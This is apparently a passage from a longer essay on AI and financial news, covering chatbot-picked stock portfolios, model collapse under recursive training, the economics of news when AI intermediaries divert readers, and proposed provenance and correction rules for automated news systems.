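In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for share portfolios every day, starting in August 2025. They recorded the answers as they arrived, so the models could not have learned the later returns in training.

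The average company in the AI-managed portfolios had been the subject of 156,800 news articles, against 16,500 for the average company in a standard database, and was about 15 times as large, according to *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary on the research site Altiorem. Semiconductor companies made up 41 percent of the portfolios. ChatGPT 5.0 put 18 to 20 percent of the money into Nvidia, and Gemini typically held four or five stocks. All the models are older than the ones most people use now.

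Over six months the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points. When Carlin and colleagues compared each share with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage shrank to 0.64 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The models had bought large, fashionable companies in a period when those did well, rather than finding undervalued ones.

It is difficult to know whether these recommendations move prices or only reflect what investors already like. For a feedback loop to exist, heavy coverage must lead models to recommend a share, people must buy it for that reason, their buying must raise the price, and the higher price must bring more coverage. The portfolios support the first step, although company size and coverage are so closely correlated that it is unclear which one the models respond to. Evidence from ChatGPT outages suggests that people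 do trade on chatbots' answers, and journalists certainly write about rising shares.

The third step is doubtful for the companies that models recommend most. Suppose a million people each put $10,000 into a portfolio like ChatGPT's. They would buy about $1.9 billion of Nvidia shares, but tens of billions of dollars' worth trade on an ordinary day. The same buying could matter much more for a mid-sized company with an exciting story. Small companies that nobody writes about could be harmed because models would not recommend them. Automated stories might help these companies both by informing readers and by giving models something to find, though nobody seems to have tested this.

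If the models' picks were pushing prices up, the chosen shares should have outperformed similar ones, but they did not do so reliably. This is only weak evidence against a strong feedback loop, because six months is a short period and the comparison shares were also large and popular, so they may have benefited from the same attention.

The evidence for mirroring is stronger on WallStreetBets, where AI-written posts tended to follow heavy buying by small investors. Professionals who use AI don't seem to crowd into the same trades. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds. Those funds build their own models and buy their own data, whereas households ask the same few chatbots.

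A better test would use the dates when a chatbot's provider switches models. If the new model recommends different shares and small investors start buying them that week, the switch is the likely cause, since its timing is unrelated to news about the companies.

### Models that learn from machine text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) popularized the fear of "model collapse", in which models get worse when they learn from the output of earlier models. In an experiment from an earlier version of the paper, the researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level.

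An invented example shows how errors build up. Suppose profit growth averages 5 percent across companies, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A program estimates the average from 100 real companies, so its typical error is 10/√100 = 1 point. It then makes up 100 companies based on its estimate, and the next program estimates the average from only those. Each generation adds a new error of typically 1 point, and no real data corrects it. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical error after t generations is √t points.

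Now let every program keep all the earlier data, both real and made up. The newest batch is half of the second program's data, a third of the third program's and so on, so each new error counts for less. The typical error is

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.29 points. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast for real generative models. Collapse occurred when machine text replaced the original data, and didn't when the two accumulated together.

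In a third case, which is closer to news, each program discards the old data and learns from its predecessor's output plus some fresh facts. If a fraction f of the data is fresh, only 1 − f of the old error carries over, and the squared error settles at 1/(1 − (1 − f)²).

| What each new program learns from | Typical error after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous program's output | 10 points |
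| The same, with 1 percent fresh facts | 6.6 points |
| The same, with 10 percent fresh facts | 2.3 points |
| The same, with 50 percent fresh facts | 1.2 points |
| All earlier data, including the original facts | 1.3 points |

The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when machine text replaces all real data, and adds that even 1 percent of real data changes this result. In the example, 1 percent does stop the error from growing forever. But the error levels off at about 7 points, so the last program is still seven times as inaccurate as the first.

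Other researchers sound much more alarmed. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a proof of "strong" collapse, in which as little as 0.1 percent machine text in the training data can stop a model from improving as more data is added. This doesn't contradict the table, which shows whether each generation is worse than the last.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said there was no collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on the assumption that developers delete all their data after each round, which developers don't do.

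They do take the loss of rare cases seriously. Suppose 1 company in 100 has committed fraud. A random batch of 100 companies then has a 37 percent chance of containing no fraud (0.99 to the 100th power). A program that learned from such a batch would never generate a fraud case, and neither would later programs trained on its output. Averages could stay nearly right while the events investors most need to hear about disappeared.

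### How far this applies to news

Unlike an archive of old web text, financial news receives new data every quarter, when thousands of companies publish results drawn from their accounts rather than from a model's earlier output. Last year's numbers also lose relevance quickly. A news system is therefore more like the lower rows of the table than the top one, and a general collapse of earnings news seems unlikely.

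Company filings are a better check on figures than on explanations. A filing gives a new profit figure but may not include the reason customers left. A model can fill that gap with the reason most articles give, which the next model then finds in print. Filings are also becoming partly machine-written, so even a first-hand source may not be written entirely by people.

The loop is quicker when a chatbot searches the web, because it can read a machine-written article within minutes of publication, while a new model may take months to train. Suppose each summary keeps 95 percent of its source's statements correct. Five summaries made directly from a company filing are each 95 percent correct, but if each is made from the one before, the fifth is about 77 percent correct (0.95 to the fifth power), assuming that no step repairs an earlier mistake.

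Using several models may help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that diversity among models reduces knowledge collapse, a continuous narrowing of ideas. But the protection is limited because models from different companies share some of their errors, as the risk floor in Ross and colleagues' work showed. None of this research used financial news, so how quickly a news archive would narrow is unknown.

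### Who pays for the first report

A model can repeat facts only if somebody has found them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, argue that AI may reduce the number of facts there are to repeat. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Finding out something new is expensive, and repeating it costs almost nothing.
2. News outlets recover the expense from readers' visits, mainly through advertising.
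3. An AI service answers readers' questions with what the outlets found. Fewer people visit the outlets, and the service does not compensate them.
4. The outlets earn less and do less original reporting.
5. Old news loses its value, so the total stock of useful information shrinks.
6. Readers can end up knowing less, even though what remains is easier to find.

Grossman and Stiglitz argued that nobody will pay for research if everyone gets its benefit for free. The last step extends this argument to news, as Stiglitz told Fortune (2026).

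The first and fifth steps hold for finance. The second holds only in part, because banks and funds pay for terminals and fast feeds, and the model leaves out subscriptions. The argument applies better to the free sites that small investors read, where advertising matters more.

The third step is uncertain. Some studies found that older news aggregators sent readers to the original articles, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet accept that this "expansion effect" can offset the loss. They expect AI to send fewer readers, because it blends several sources and often makes the origin unclear. Licensing deals could also replace the lost income, if AI companies pay enough.

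The sixth step depends on the sizes of two opposing effects. In the model without false news, and with the settings that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their graphs, the stock of information Q changes over time as follows:

change in Q = (1 − λ) × x³e^(−0.6x) − 0.75Q, where x = γQ

λ is the share of readers' time that AI and other intermediaries take from news outlets. γ measures how easily readers can use the information that exists, so x is roughly what one reader can draw on. The term x³e^(−0.6x) is the value of new reporting relative to its cost. It is low when little is known, because reporters need something to start from, and low again when most of the easy discoveries are over. The last term is news going out of date. Setting the change to zero and solving for the highest stable level gives:

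| | Total stock (Q) | What a reader can draw on (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries take 20 percent of readers' time | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| They take 40 percent | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| They take 20 percent, but information is 1.4 times as easy to use | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| They take 40 percent, and information is 1.4 times as easy to use | 4.5 | 6.4 |

In the last row, there is about a quarter less information, but the reader is still slightly better off than at the start. If intermediaries take more than about 50 percent without making information easier to use, the only possible long-run level of information is zero, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call "information collapse". With the easier access in the last two rows, the limit rises to about 64 percent.

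These settings were meant for drawing graphs, and nobody has matched them to a real market. Li (2025) raises this objection in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"* and asks for a threshold at which the harm outweighs the benefit. This matters because modest changes in λ and γ reverse the answer, as the table shows.

There are two further objections from finance. The model assumes that every outlet produces different information, but more than half of the articles in one large sample of stock news were follow-ups to an existing story. Readers would lose little if some of those disappeared. Listed companies must also publish their results whether or not a newspaper can afford a reporter. The reporting at risk is the kind that companies would rather not see, such as an investigation of a supplier or of false accounts.

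The model also leaves out reputation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which greater worry about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news overall but raised demand for the most trusted sources. A trusted outlet might therefore gain from a flood of AI-generated text. But errors in AI answers currently give readers a reason to look at the original article. As the answers improve, fewer readers will do so, which could reduce reporters' income.

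### Rules for a system that does both jobs

A news company may soon run one system that reads the news, writes summaries and sends scores to trading programs. Mostly indirect evidence suggests six rules for such a system.

The system should trace each claim to its first source and link to it. The example of five successive summaries shows what is lost when it doesn't. Li recommends provenance and attribution partly because they send readers back to the outlets that paid for the reporting. Whether readers would follow the links often enough to fund any reporting is untested.

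A trading program should count a story's original sources rather than the articles that repeat them. The five reports of the false tariff headline in April 2025 probably carried no more information than one. Software can easily group near-identical articles, and researchers already do this. Recombined stories, which confused the professionals in Fedyk and Hodson's study, are harder to group. No published trial has compared a trading program that counts original sources with one that counts articles.

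An AI system that writes news should not use its own earlier output as evidence. Research on model collapse supports this, and *Context Collapse* lists filtering by provenance among the remedies. A publisher can log everything it generates, so it doesn't need detection software for its own work. Hidden markers like those China requires could help it identify other publishers' machine-generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps models stable, but the right proportion for a news archive is unknown.

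An AI system that writes financial news should mark what it has inferred. A program that reads "profit fell because of weak demand" in a summary can't determine from the text whether the company gave that reason or a model inferred it. A label such as "inferred from the sales figures" would warn the next reader while keeping the kind of explanation that AP's templates left out. This recommendation is based on reasoning alone, and people might ignore the labels.

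A news publisher should publish corrections that machines can read. A useful correction would identify the original item, the wrong statement, the right one and the time, so that a program that had stored the mistake could replace it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that too few people correct false information because everyone benefits but the corrector bears the cost. A publisher also has to draw attention to its own mistakes. Corrections might do little for the largest shares, whose prices recovered within minutes in 2025. They would probably help more with small companies and with archives, where an error can remain for years before a program finds it.

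Finally, the system should slow down when a claim has only one origin, unless that origin is the organisation that made the decision. Nearly all true earnings news originates with the company alone, so the system should publish it at once. It should wait for confirmation when the only origin is an anonymous account describing somebody else's decision.

The best evidence for waiting comes from RavenPack's mislabelled articles, whose effect on prices mostly disappeared within two minutes. But a program that waits can miss gains on true headlines. Suppose a program that trades immediately gains 0.5 percent on a true headline and loses 3 percent on a false one. Waiting is more profitable if more than 1 in 7 such headlines are false, since 0.5 × 6/7 equals 3 × 1/7. For most sources the proportion is surely lower, so a fund that cares only about its own profit will usually trade at once. A publisher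 has more reason to wait, because its readers bear the losses from a false alert and may stop using the publisher.
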